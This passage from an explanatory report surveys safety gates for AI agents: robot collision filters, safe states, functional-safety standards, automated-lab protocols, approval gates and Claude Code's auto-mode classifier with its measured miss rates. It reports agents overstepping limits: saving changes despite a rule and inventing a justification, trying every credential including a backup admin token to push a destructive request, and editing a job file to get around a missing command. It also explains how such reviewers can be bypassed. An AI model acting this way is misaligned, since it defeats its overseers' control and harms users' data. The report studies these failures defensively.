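The sample is small, and a hand-carried obstacle doesn't move exactly the same way twice. But the result agrees with much larger simulated tests, where the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of attempts and left task success almost unchanged. The filter clearly helps, but three contacts in 16 attempts would be far too many if the obstacle were a person's hand.

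Better perception would probably not remove all the remaining collisions. In one simulated condition, the obstacle was disturbed in 46% of attempts without the filter and 22.4% with it. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the figure was still 18.4%. The filter only approximates how the arm's joints will move, and nothing guards the elbow or upper arm. The measure was strict, however, counting any displacement over 1 mm even if the arm had not touched the obstacle.

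The filter also guarded the wrong object in six of 624 simulated attempts, because the model that names the obstacle chose a plausible but incorrect phrase. If no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal's software sends the policy's original command to the arm and logs the event. The filter thus fails open, like GitLab's sandbox, when the filter is most likely to be needed. Agarwal therefore describes the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

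A general language model makes decisions slowly, so it needs a filter that can act between them. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o steered a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and could update its commands at most 1.5 times per second. At the top speed in the prompt, 0.5 metres per second, the robot would travel 33 cm between updates. The researchers also set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second in the prompt, because the model otherwise tended to output zero. That left the filter, which checks several time steps ahead, to stop the robot.

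### Guarantees and estimates

Some researchers conclude from problems like the faulty probe that sandboxes, dry runs and rollback are guarantees in software but only estimates in the physical world. People built the digital environment, so they can require approval before an action, hold network traffic while somebody decides, and test an agent on an exact copy. Hardware engineers have a counterpart to each of these, but they can't pause a physical event, such as a falling load, to wait for approval. A simulation also leaves things out, a log records sensor measurements that may not match what happened, and a filter works from an estimated state.

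Software safeguards are less reliable than the argument implies. An agent's write can escape from BranchFS through a symbolic link, GitLab's sandbox can fail to start while the job keeps running, and no copy of a program includes the bank it pays through. Still, people correct software and hardware errors differently. An engineer who finds the faulty link can reproduce the escape, fix it and show that this route is closed. Recalibrating a probe reduces its error without eliminating it, and the probe may drift again. The argument is strongest for rollback, because a saved copy can restore a private file exactly and there is no equivalent for a cracked flask.

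Some physical safeguards are also better understood than their software equivalents. A contactor cuts the power regardless of what code the agent has written, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from how similar switches wear out. Few software sandboxes have a comparable estimate.

Proponents of the argument also regard collision avoidance as largely solved. They would rather see more work on whether an action is right in its context, so that a robot doesn't, for example, put a soft toy on a hot stove. Agarwal's results suggest that they are too optimistic about collision avoidance in robots that locate obstacles by camera.

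### When stopping is dangerous

The same researchers warn that stopping, usually the safe default in software, can do harm in the physical world. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot that freezes may still be holding something hot. Engineers' partial answer is the safe state, a condition a machine can stay in without hurting anyone.

For most machines, the safe state is having no power. A heater cools down, and a conveyor belt coasts to a halt. Where gravity would make a power loss dangerous, designers can change the machine. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires a robot arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. A brake that closes when power is lost can do this.

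A walking humanoid has no safe unpowered state, because it falls over without power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. Under the relevant electrical standard, EN 60204-1, a Category 0 stop removes power at once, while a Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop first and then removes power. Their robot makes a controlled stop but then needs power to remain standing. They tentatively compare this with Category 1, but say that a firm classification would require tests of how the robot stops and whether it ever removes the power.

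A quicker stop can also be more dangerous for a humanoid, since sudden braking may tip it over. If the stop command arrives mid-step, the robot generally has to finish the step first. After that, it stays safe only while its balancing software and sensors keep working. During hardware tests, engineers could suspend the robot from an overhead harness to make cutting the power safe, but this isn't possible once the robot is walking around a factory.

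The safe state can also change during a task. While the flask contains water, switching off the heater is enough. Once it contains reagents that release their own heat, the chemist may need the cooling pump and stirrer to keep running, on a power supply that the stop button doesn't cut. The stop procedure for each phase has to be ready before the run begins. Preparing these procedures answers much of the objection to stopping, but if the system chooses between them from sensor readings, a faulty sensor can make it choose the wrong one.

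### What ISO 10218 and IEC 61508 cover

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for robot manufacturers and one for the companies that install robots in a workplace. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition adds limits on stopping time and distance, requirements for cybersecurity, and protection against corrupted or delayed messages. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because a robot that is safe with a soft gripper may not be safe with a knife. The standard does not cover medical robots, service robots for the public or household products, so it would not apply to a commercial version of the household robot in D-World. It would not apply to the chemist's heater either, because the heater isn't a robot.

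IEC 61508 is a functional safety standard that applies to many industries. It covers the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that have to work correctly to keep people safe, and grades their reliability by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 10218 requires the safety functions of robots above the Class I limits to reach SIL 2 or an equivalent level. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

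Engineers can make that calculation for a contactor. They know how many times it can switch before it wears out, what share of its failures is dangerous and how many of those the monitoring will detect. The method fits a learned policy badly because the policy fails on particular scenes rather than through wear, so its failure rate depends on what is in front of the camera. There is also no complete specification of correct behaviour to check it against.

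Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company would need about three million hours of operation without one, which would take one robot running continuously about 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months if they met representative conditions and nobody updated the policy during the test.

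Designers therefore usually leave the learned controller out of the safety claim and rely on simpler parts around it. In Ding and colleagues' cell, engineers can use established methods to assess the light curtain, the stop button and the safety controller, but not yet the final step, because the robot's own balancing software has to carry out the stop on a computer that has no safety rating. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead proposes using barrier functions to build compliance with the standard into the robot. Such a filter can enforce a speed or distance limit, but the sensors and processor it relies on would still have to meet the required level of reliability.

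NVIDIA's warehouse system goes further and gives learned perception a role in the safety function. A forklift's own sensors often register the walls of a trailer as obstacles and stop it. The system therefore uses cameras in the building to check for people, and temporarily mutes the forklift's sensors if it detects nobody in the loading area. If it misses someone, that person could lose the sensors' protection. To reduce this risk, a separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, failing lights and unfamiliar images, and restores the forklift's sensors if it finds any. NVIDIA reports that the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but this inspection does not certify an installed system. NVIDIA also says the design comes with documentation for ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, and for a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

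## How do automated laboratories let an AI run real experiments?

An automated laboratory combines all four stages in one workflow. The agent uses the results of each experiment to plan the next protocol, so it returns to the first stage, perhaps several times a day. The gates therefore have to work repeatedly, often at night when nobody is in the room.

Researchers call an automated laboratory run by an AI a self-driving laboratory, though the AI doesn't need to be a language model. In 2020 a mobile robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, and a statistical method chose each batch. In their review *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, since extended to September 2026, Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) argue that language models help most with ambiguous material, such as a scientist's instructions or an equipment manual. They consider the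 models less suitable for directly controlling safety-critical quantities such as temperature.

### Five levels of laboratory autonomy

Kumar and colleagues define five levels. The last column applies them to the chemist's heater.

| Level | What the system does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, advice | Proposes experiments or procedures | Chooses and carries out every action | The agent suggests a heating schedule |
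| L2, computation only | Uses software, databases and code, but moves no equipment | Does the physical work | The agent runs schedules on the simulated flask |
| L3, supervised execution | Generates procedures that control equipment | Authorises key steps or resolves exceptions | The heater runs each schedule after the chemist approves it |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments within a predefined safe domain, using automatic measurements | Sets the domain | The agent picks the next schedule below 80 °C from the last result |
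| L5, extended research | Revises plans, recovers from failures and pursues goals with several stages, under safety, resource and access limits | Intervenes rarely | The agent tries a different reaction when no schedule works |

This scale combines the stage with the level of autonomy. The step from L2 to L3 changes where the system's actions take effect, while the steps from L3 to L5 mostly change who decides. A system can be at L4 for one task and L1 for another. To place a system at a high level, its developers have to demonstrate that it can act, respond to feedback, recover from failures and stay within its limits, not just generate a plan.

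### A transaction for physical steps

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If a bank transfer fails halfway, the database restores the first account's balance. *Safe-SDL* proposes treating laboratory operations in the same way. Its protocol is called CRUTD, after the first five of its six phases. Suppose an agent wants to add a catalyst to a warm flask:

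1. Create: the agent submits the change it wants, and the software logs the request along with the agent's reasoning.
2. Read and lock: the software reserves the flask and the pump so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a digital twin simulates the whole addition. Checking only the final temperature would miss a dangerous peak on the way.
4. Test: the software checks the simulated path against the laboratory's operational design domain, which is a set of limits cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 on the laboratory's state x. For a limit of 80 °C, c(x) = T − 80. The check also allows for uncertainty in the twin's parameters.
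5. Do: the pump adds the catalyst while sensors follow the flask. The software aborts the step if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. Confirm: the software checks that the flask has reached the intended state, within a tolerance, and releases the lock.

If a request fails the test or something goes wrong during execution, the software aborts the transaction and logs the failure. In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, the agent asks to add all the catalyst at once. The twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, which the reactor can't handle, so the software rejects the request. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and that request passes.

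The paper presents this as a real intervention in a laboratory running UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but doesn't identify the reaction. UniLabOS reportedly uses some of the same ideas, such as authorising a step before the equipment moves and checking the result with sensors. But the paper leaves deployment results to a later version, so the complete protocol is best read as a proposed design.

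### Why aborting an experiment does not undo it

During the first four phases, the software can abort a request as a database would, by discarding it, because nothing physical has changed. Once the pump has started, there may be half a dose of catalyst in the flask, and no command can remove it. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after an abort but doesn't define it for a physical step.

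Once reagents are mixed, aborting the experiment has to mean bringing it to a safe state, as an emergency stop does. A compensating step such as diluting the mixture might reduce the danger, but it also changes what is in the flask.

After an aborted experiment, the laboratory should keep the flask locked until somebody has established what it contains. Otherwise, the next experiment may start with the wrong mixture. By contrast, a database can release its lock after an abort because the old record has been restored.

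A reaction also continues while the software checks a request, whereas a locked database record stays the same. If the simulation takes five minutes, the sensor readings from phase 2 are five minutes old when the pump starts, so the software needs to read the sensors again just before phase 5 and repeat the simulation if the flask's contents have changed too much.

The final phase depends on what the instruments can distinguish. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an AI-directed laboratory made the intended product along with a by-product of the same molecular mass. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Under CRUTD, the faulty step would probably have passed its confirmation. The remedy was to add a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy.

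### An agent that chooses measurements within approved limits

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a narrower job on a real instrument. It had to find which of six oxidants, at which of four doses, produced the most of a particular dye. The 24 reactions and four controls each sat in their own small well on a plate. For each measurement, or injection, the instrument drew a tiny sample from a well, separated its components by liquid chromatography and identified them by mass.

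Before the campaign, the researcher approved its objective, the measure of success, the instrument's method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. A separate switch enabled the agent to act. The agent could then choose the next well, interpret the result, repeat a doubtful measurement or end the campaign without asking again. The approval therefore gave the agent standing authority, but only over one plate and a limited number of measurements.

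The agent could not approve its own campaign, exceed the injection limit, run an unregistered sample or take the instrument from another user. It also could not delete records or alter the log of its own actions. Software outside the model enforced these rules, with one set of checks on the laboratory's server and another on the computer that controlled the instrument. The agent could not send commands directly to the instrument.

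The campaign used 20 injections. In the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It ranked potassium permanganate far above the other oxidants. The next three reached 7% to 8% of the best well's response and were too close to rank. The agent also flagged two wells as probable failed sample transfers, and neither yielded usable data.

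The researchers then measured the same instrument traces with the manufacturer's software. The same oxidant ranked first, and the next three produced 7.4% to 8.2% of its response. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a reference sample of the dye produced the same signals. These checks support the agent's interpretation of the data, but they don't show that the ranking would hold if the reactions were repeated, because each combination of oxidant and dose had only one well.

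The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one case, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had switched on execution. In the others, it repeated a request, submitted a well already in the queue, tried to create a second campaign, or made a request when the instrument was busy or its queue was full. The limits caught ordinary mistakes that would mostly have wasted time or injections. No request named an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test how the software would respond to one.

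One limit was easy for a human to bypass. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went straight into the campaign record without formal approval. The agent ended up needing only 20 campaign injections, but a gate still needs a proper procedure for changing its limits, because people will otherwise edit the record.

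Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It blocks further submissions but lets an injection already in progress finish, which is reasonable for an instrument that draws a tiny sample but not for a heater.

The agent measured every well, so the campaign did not show whether it could make good choices under a tight limit on injections. Liu and colleagues replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for each well the agent picked. With limits of one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more, in all 14. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take an average of 14.5.

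The researchers acknowledge that a random order is a weak baseline, and they did not compare the agent with established statistical methods. In the replay, the injection limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at injection 21.

### Checking every movement

Measuring a prepared sample changes little in the laboratory. A robot that picks up containers and pours liquids can break or spill things, so each movement needs a closer check. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, describe an agent for a robot arm whose every action passes through a three-part gate:

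Γ(s, a) = Γ_intf(s, a) ∧ Γ_proc(s, a) ∧ Γ_phys(s, a)

Here, s is the state of the laboratory, a is the proposed action, and ∧ means "and". Each part equals 1 if the action passes and 0 if it fails, so a single failure blocks the action.

The interface part, Γ_intf, checks that the command is well formed. The procedure part, Γ_proc, checks that the command fits what has happened so far. For example, it stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while still holding a test tube. The physics part, Γ_phys, checks that the movement or measurement is possible in the current state. When the gate blocks an action, the software reports which rule the action broke, and the agent tries another. The state comes from a camera, a balance and a meter, so a wrong reading can lead to a wrong decision by the gate, as a faulty probe can with a barrier filter.

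After each experiment, LabEvolver also stores lessons about what worked and which actions the gate blocked, and it retrieves the relevant ones before the next experiment. Wang and colleagues tested this memory by having the robot bring a solution to pH 5. The agent reached the target both with and without the memory when running on each of the three language models in the table.

| Model | Blocked actions without memory | Blocked actions with memory | Minutes without memory | Minutes with memory |
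|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15 | 2 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 22.0 | 19.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the Qwen model. Each figure also comes from a single result, so chance may explain some of the differences. The paper's headline claim of 60% fewer blocked actions and 48.2% less time comes from a different comparison, with ReAct, a common method in which a model reasons between actions. The 60% is a drop from five blocked actions to two across three runs.

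A lower count means the agent proposed fewer actions that the gate flagged as wrong. It doesn't measure how many bad actions the gate let through, which matters more for safety. People wrote the safety rules and the arm's basic skills, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these may not cover unfamiliar operations or new kinds of failure.

The same robot learned to pour accurately by practising. In 40 trials with water, it adjusted how fast it tilted its wrist and how early it stopped. After it adapted further to water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 test pours were within 0.2 g of the target. This exploration on real hardware was acceptable because the liquids were harmless. Practising with a corrosive liquid would require different safety precautions, even if the movements were identical.

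### Approving a plan, or checking a script

Osprey is an agent framework for facilities such as particle accelerators. According to *Safe-SDL*, Osprey requires a person to approve a complete plan, including the dependencies between steps, before any hardware moves. But the framework's own paper, *Osprey* (2025), calls human oversight of plans "optional". Whether anyone approves a plan may therefore depend on how a facility sets up the software.

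Reviewing a whole plan can reveal conflicts that are invisible in single steps, such as a valve that closes at step 2 but has to be open at step 7. But an early measurement may make the later steps wrong, and the laboratory then needs a new approval or a second check during execution.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes such a check in Osprey. Each tool call passes through a gate that filters commands, checks their scope and limits, confirms authorisation and verifies the log before anything reaches the hardware. Several accelerators now use Osprey. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, it can write control logic and change settings directly. The facility has one control system with a few million channels, so operators can't simply give an agent access to one instrument and block it from the rest. Osprey's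 use at working facilities suggests that operators find the gate practical, but doesn't show how many harmful commands it would stop.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's VERID, which checks an agent's scripts in a digital twin. The twin tracks the position of every container, the volume of liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. VERID first runs a script in a copy of the twin, then checks it again against the live twin just before sending it to the equipment. This second check addresses the problem of out-of-date readings in CRUTD. In supervised runs, an operator's approval applies only to the script VERID checked, so the agent can't substitute another afterwards.

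VERID's twin mainly keeps track of the state of the labware rather than simulating the physics in detail. It can detect that a well is empty, that a plate still has its lid on or that a container would overflow. In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipettes into a trough. The twin rejected the move because the pipettes needed 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent then used seven pipettes and left the eighth outside the trough.

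The gate had prevented a collision, but the new script it approved still spoiled some of the data through an error that the twin did not model. Mixing the dye left a film inside seven of the tips that washed into the samples. Those wells received about 41% too much dye, which made the eighth pipette, which had stayed dry, look faulty. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different pipette left dry, and the apparent fault moved to that pipette.

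### What people still did

In 2026, Google ran laboratory experiments with a preview version of its Gemini 4 Argon model, using real pipetting equipment but only food colouring and water. In the first of three case studies, the agent had to dilute dyes by half at each step. It noticed that most of the dilutions were much too weak and suspected poor mixing. A person watching video of the wells saw that some pipette tips were also pressing against the bottom. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

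In the second study, which included the pipette problem, people decided which limitations to accept and which the agent should try to overcome. In the third, the agent worked unsupervised to identify the dyes in unknown mixtures. One agent finished with an error score of 307, where lower is better. Its successor, which received its notes, scored 58 on a new set of mixtures. But when agents had only one attempt per set, the score was slightly worse after notes were passed on, 162 instead of 142. With so few runs, it isn't clear how much the notes helped.

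| System | What it has done with real equipment | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' agent | Selected and interpreted measurements on one instrument | Reviewed the design, prepared the whole plate by hand, set the limits and asked for every well |
| LabEvolver | Poured liquids and adjusted their acidity and conductivity | Wrote the arm's skills and safety rules |
| VERID | Pipetted, diluted and measured dyed water | Found one cause of error, chose which problems to pursue and approved scripts in supervised runs |
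| Osprey | Analysed data and changed settings at accelerators | Approved plans where the facility required it |
| CRUTD | No reported results for the complete protocol | Not applicable |

None of these agents carried out a chemical synthesis from beginning to end. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2026 system that comes closer. It extracted published procedures, translated them into a formal chemical language, simulated them for the available hardware, and carried out six syntheses on two robotic platforms. Because those procedures had already worked elsewhere, its agent faced less uncertainty than one designing a new reaction.

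### Can the models recognise laboratory hazards?

Gates have to catch more mistakes when an agent understands laboratory hazards poorly. LabSafety Bench tests whether language models can identify hazards, evaluate procedures and choose the right response to an emergency. *Safe-SDL* reports that models frequently missed hazards in complex scenarios, and concludes that safety mechanisms around the model are essential. The paper gives no scores, and the results predate Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They support caution but don't measure how well the newest models would do.

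Kumar and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models reduced errors in quantities by more than 85% in AutoLabs, a system that turns written instructions into files for a pipetting robot. But a model can calculate the right quantity of a substance without detecting that the substance shouldn't be in the flask.

Written questions also don't test whether an agent can spot hazards. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a newer benchmark that includes images, points out that laboratory hazards, such as transparent glassware, are often hard to see. An agent might know to keep a walkway clear and still miss a glass beaker standing in it.

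The gates that researchers have demonstrated do little to make up for this weakness. Liu and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess each campaign before a person approves its limits. This timing is sensible because the laboratory agent may then work for hours without anyone watching. VERID's design includes rules that reject dangerous combinations of chemicals, but its experiments used coloured water and so could not test those rules. Delley and colleagues plan to add an automated biosecurity screen for protocols that make new DNA or RNA.

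## Who or what should check an action before it takes effect?

Liu and colleagues suggest having an AI model look for chemical hazards in a campaign before a person approves the campaign's limits. Other gates add an ordinary program that runs tests. These checks fail in different ways, but none of them helps if the agent can act without waiting for the result.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose the chemist's agent wants to replace the heating protocol that the whole laboratory shares. In a sound gate, the agent only proposes the change, and a separate program makes it:

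1. The agent files a proposal with the new protocol, its destination and the version it would replace. The agent then stops. It doesn't have the password for the shared folder.
2. The gate calculates a fingerprint of the proposal, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered a single character.
3. The chemist compares the new protocol with the current one, without relying on the agent's summary. If the chemist approves, the gate records the fingerprint, the chemist's identity and an expiry time.
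4. The separate program, which has the password, recalculates the fingerprint. It checks that the fingerprint matches, that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has edited the current protocol in the meantime. It then makes the change and marks the approval as used.

If the chemist is away, the request expires and the old protocol stays in place.

The fingerprint prevents the agent from showing the chemist one version and installing another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the same rule to automatic checks. Each verdict applies only to one version of the work, one version of the checking program and one test environment, so a corrected version needs a new verdict. NVIDIA likewise wants a fresh approval each time an agent takes an action that breaks the sandbox's limits, and considers a single approval for many runs inadequate.

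An approver may not be able to tell what a command does from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command to delete temporary files and rebuild the program. The command follows instructions in another file, which delete only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code and its history in the other. The fingerprint therefore has to cover the files that a command runs, and the approver has to see either those files or their effects.

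Telling an agent to ask first isn't a gate, because the agent can still act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports in which Claude Code saved changes to a project's history despite a written rule against doing so, in one case inventing a justification afterwards. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action, from an effective gate, which prevents the action.

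The agent also must not be able to act as the approver. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and, in some runs, an external gate. The gate refused one agent's destructive administrative request seven times. The agent had tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate that accepted any valid token would have let the request through. Such attempts were uncommon. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and without a gate or the special rules, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The study's analysis code, fixed in advance, returned no verdict, so these counts are more useful as examples than as estimates.

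### What should the approver be asked to judge?

A gate can ask about a single action, a plan, a bounded campaign or a finished result.

| Unit of approval | What the approver can judge | How often the gate asks | What the approver can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | The exact command and its target | Up to hundreds of times a day | Where a series of harmless-looking actions is leading |
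| Plan | The goal, the method and the order of steps | Once or twice per task | Details the agent hasn't worked out, and later departures from the plan |
| Bounded campaign | The permitted actions, targets and totals | Once per campaign | A bad choice within the limits |
| Finished result | The actual changes and test results | Once per task | Anything that has already left the private copy |

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. People also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions in plans. But a plan gives them something to disagree with, whereas few users will have an opinion about a command that lists the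 files in a folder.

Software can also decide when a plan needs review. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that learns this from a user's past decisions. A simulated user who approved 95% of requests no longer had to approve low-risk plans, although changes to security-sensitive files still triggered a check. But a high approval rate may reflect inattention rather than trust, in which case the system removes checks for a user who was already paying little attention to them.

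Reviewing an agent's finished work is effective when the agent has worked on a private copy, because the reviewer can discard the whole result. It fails when something has already left that copy. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, the file system proposed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves a person to review them at the end. On one set of tasks, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% of runs with no approval at all, partly because nobody can recall a credential that an agent has sent out.

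These units can work together. The chemist could approve a plan, let the agent carry out the reversible steps, and then approve the order for an expensive reagent separately.

### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue occurs when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. It is a risk under the policies that Waghmare and Sufi replayed. The largest body of evidence on how people respond to requests comes from Anthropic, which has usage data for Claude Code but also sells it. Anthropic reported all of these figures itself and used some of them to justify replacing human approval with its own software.

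Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if one action in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.8% of them.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong answer. Developers protecting their own data might do better, but they could still miss many dangerous commands.

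Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor Claude's work instead of approving each action.

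The data only partly support this. People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions help keep the work on track, but they don't show that users step in before damage occurs. A user who is watching can stop a long, misguided rewrite, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone reacts.

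The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Claude classified the calls from limited context and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. Some of the calls were probably simulated. If 0.8% is roughly right and software could identify irreversible actions in advance, requiring approval only for those actions would mean asking a person about fewer than 1% of calls.

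### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings files can't turn on auto mode, so a downloaded project can't use them to replace permission prompts with the classifier.

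Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit the project folder without review because version control makes the edits easy to inspect. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its fast first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages Claude has read, so hostile instructions in them can't reach it directly. But this also means it can't check whether Claude looked up a job number or made it up. After a refusal, Claude receives the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user is brought in.

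A miss is a harmful action that a reviewer allows, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. Anthropic reported that the original version raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history.

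Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness independently. They sent 128 requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simulated system where other people's jobs had similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that affected something the user hadn't authorised.

The classifier never reviewed file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed anything. When the usual command for cancelling a job wasn't available, Claude sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Exempting file edits makes sense for source code, but not for a file that controls live operations. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review.

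| Test of auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
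| Ji and colleagues: the 160 actions the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues say their rates are not comparable with the 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic has also changed auto mode since their test. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, so a company choosing an automated reviewer needs to test it on requests like those its staff make.

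A reviewer can also judge a command better if it sees what the command does. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which takes a snapshot of the current state and runs each command in a container with no network access. It then gives a separate model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. As with D-World's simulation gate, the agent's action is only exploratory until the reviewer has seen its effects.

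In one example, a user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tool deployed the project but also overwrote a source file. Caper detected the overwritten file and refused, so the agent copied the files itself.

Wu and colleagues then compared the systems on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless versions, while the same reviewer without the report of effects blocked 61.8% because it could not distinguish them from the dangerous ones.

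The comparison is less direct than it looks because Wu and colleagues built these tasks around the problem that Caper addresses, ran each one only once, and used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier. Caper can't test a command whose result depends on a live service, and a malicious program could detect the container and do nothing harmful until it runs outside.

Willison (2026), a software developer, similarly warns in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a project's instructions might tell the agent to fetch files with a package before running the tests, and that the package might steal data. He accepts that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't work, but he wants more independent evidence for auto mode and would rather limit what agents can access. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

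### Release on a passing test

Some checks don't require judgment. A schema check confirms that a proposal has the right form, for example that a temperature is a number with a unit. A policy rule compares the temperature with a fixed limit, such as 80 °C. A test runs the agent's work and checks the outcome. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) places verification in the harness, outside the model.

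For these checks to work as a gate, the agent must not control the program that runs them. Suppose the chemist's agent has repaired the scoring program and submits the new version. A controller copies it into a clean environment, runs tests that the agent can't edit, and records the result with the version's fingerprint. Only a separate release controller can update the shared program, and it does so only if there is a recorded pass for that exact version. It should also require proof that the tests ran, because a controller that only checks for failures would release a program whose tests never started.

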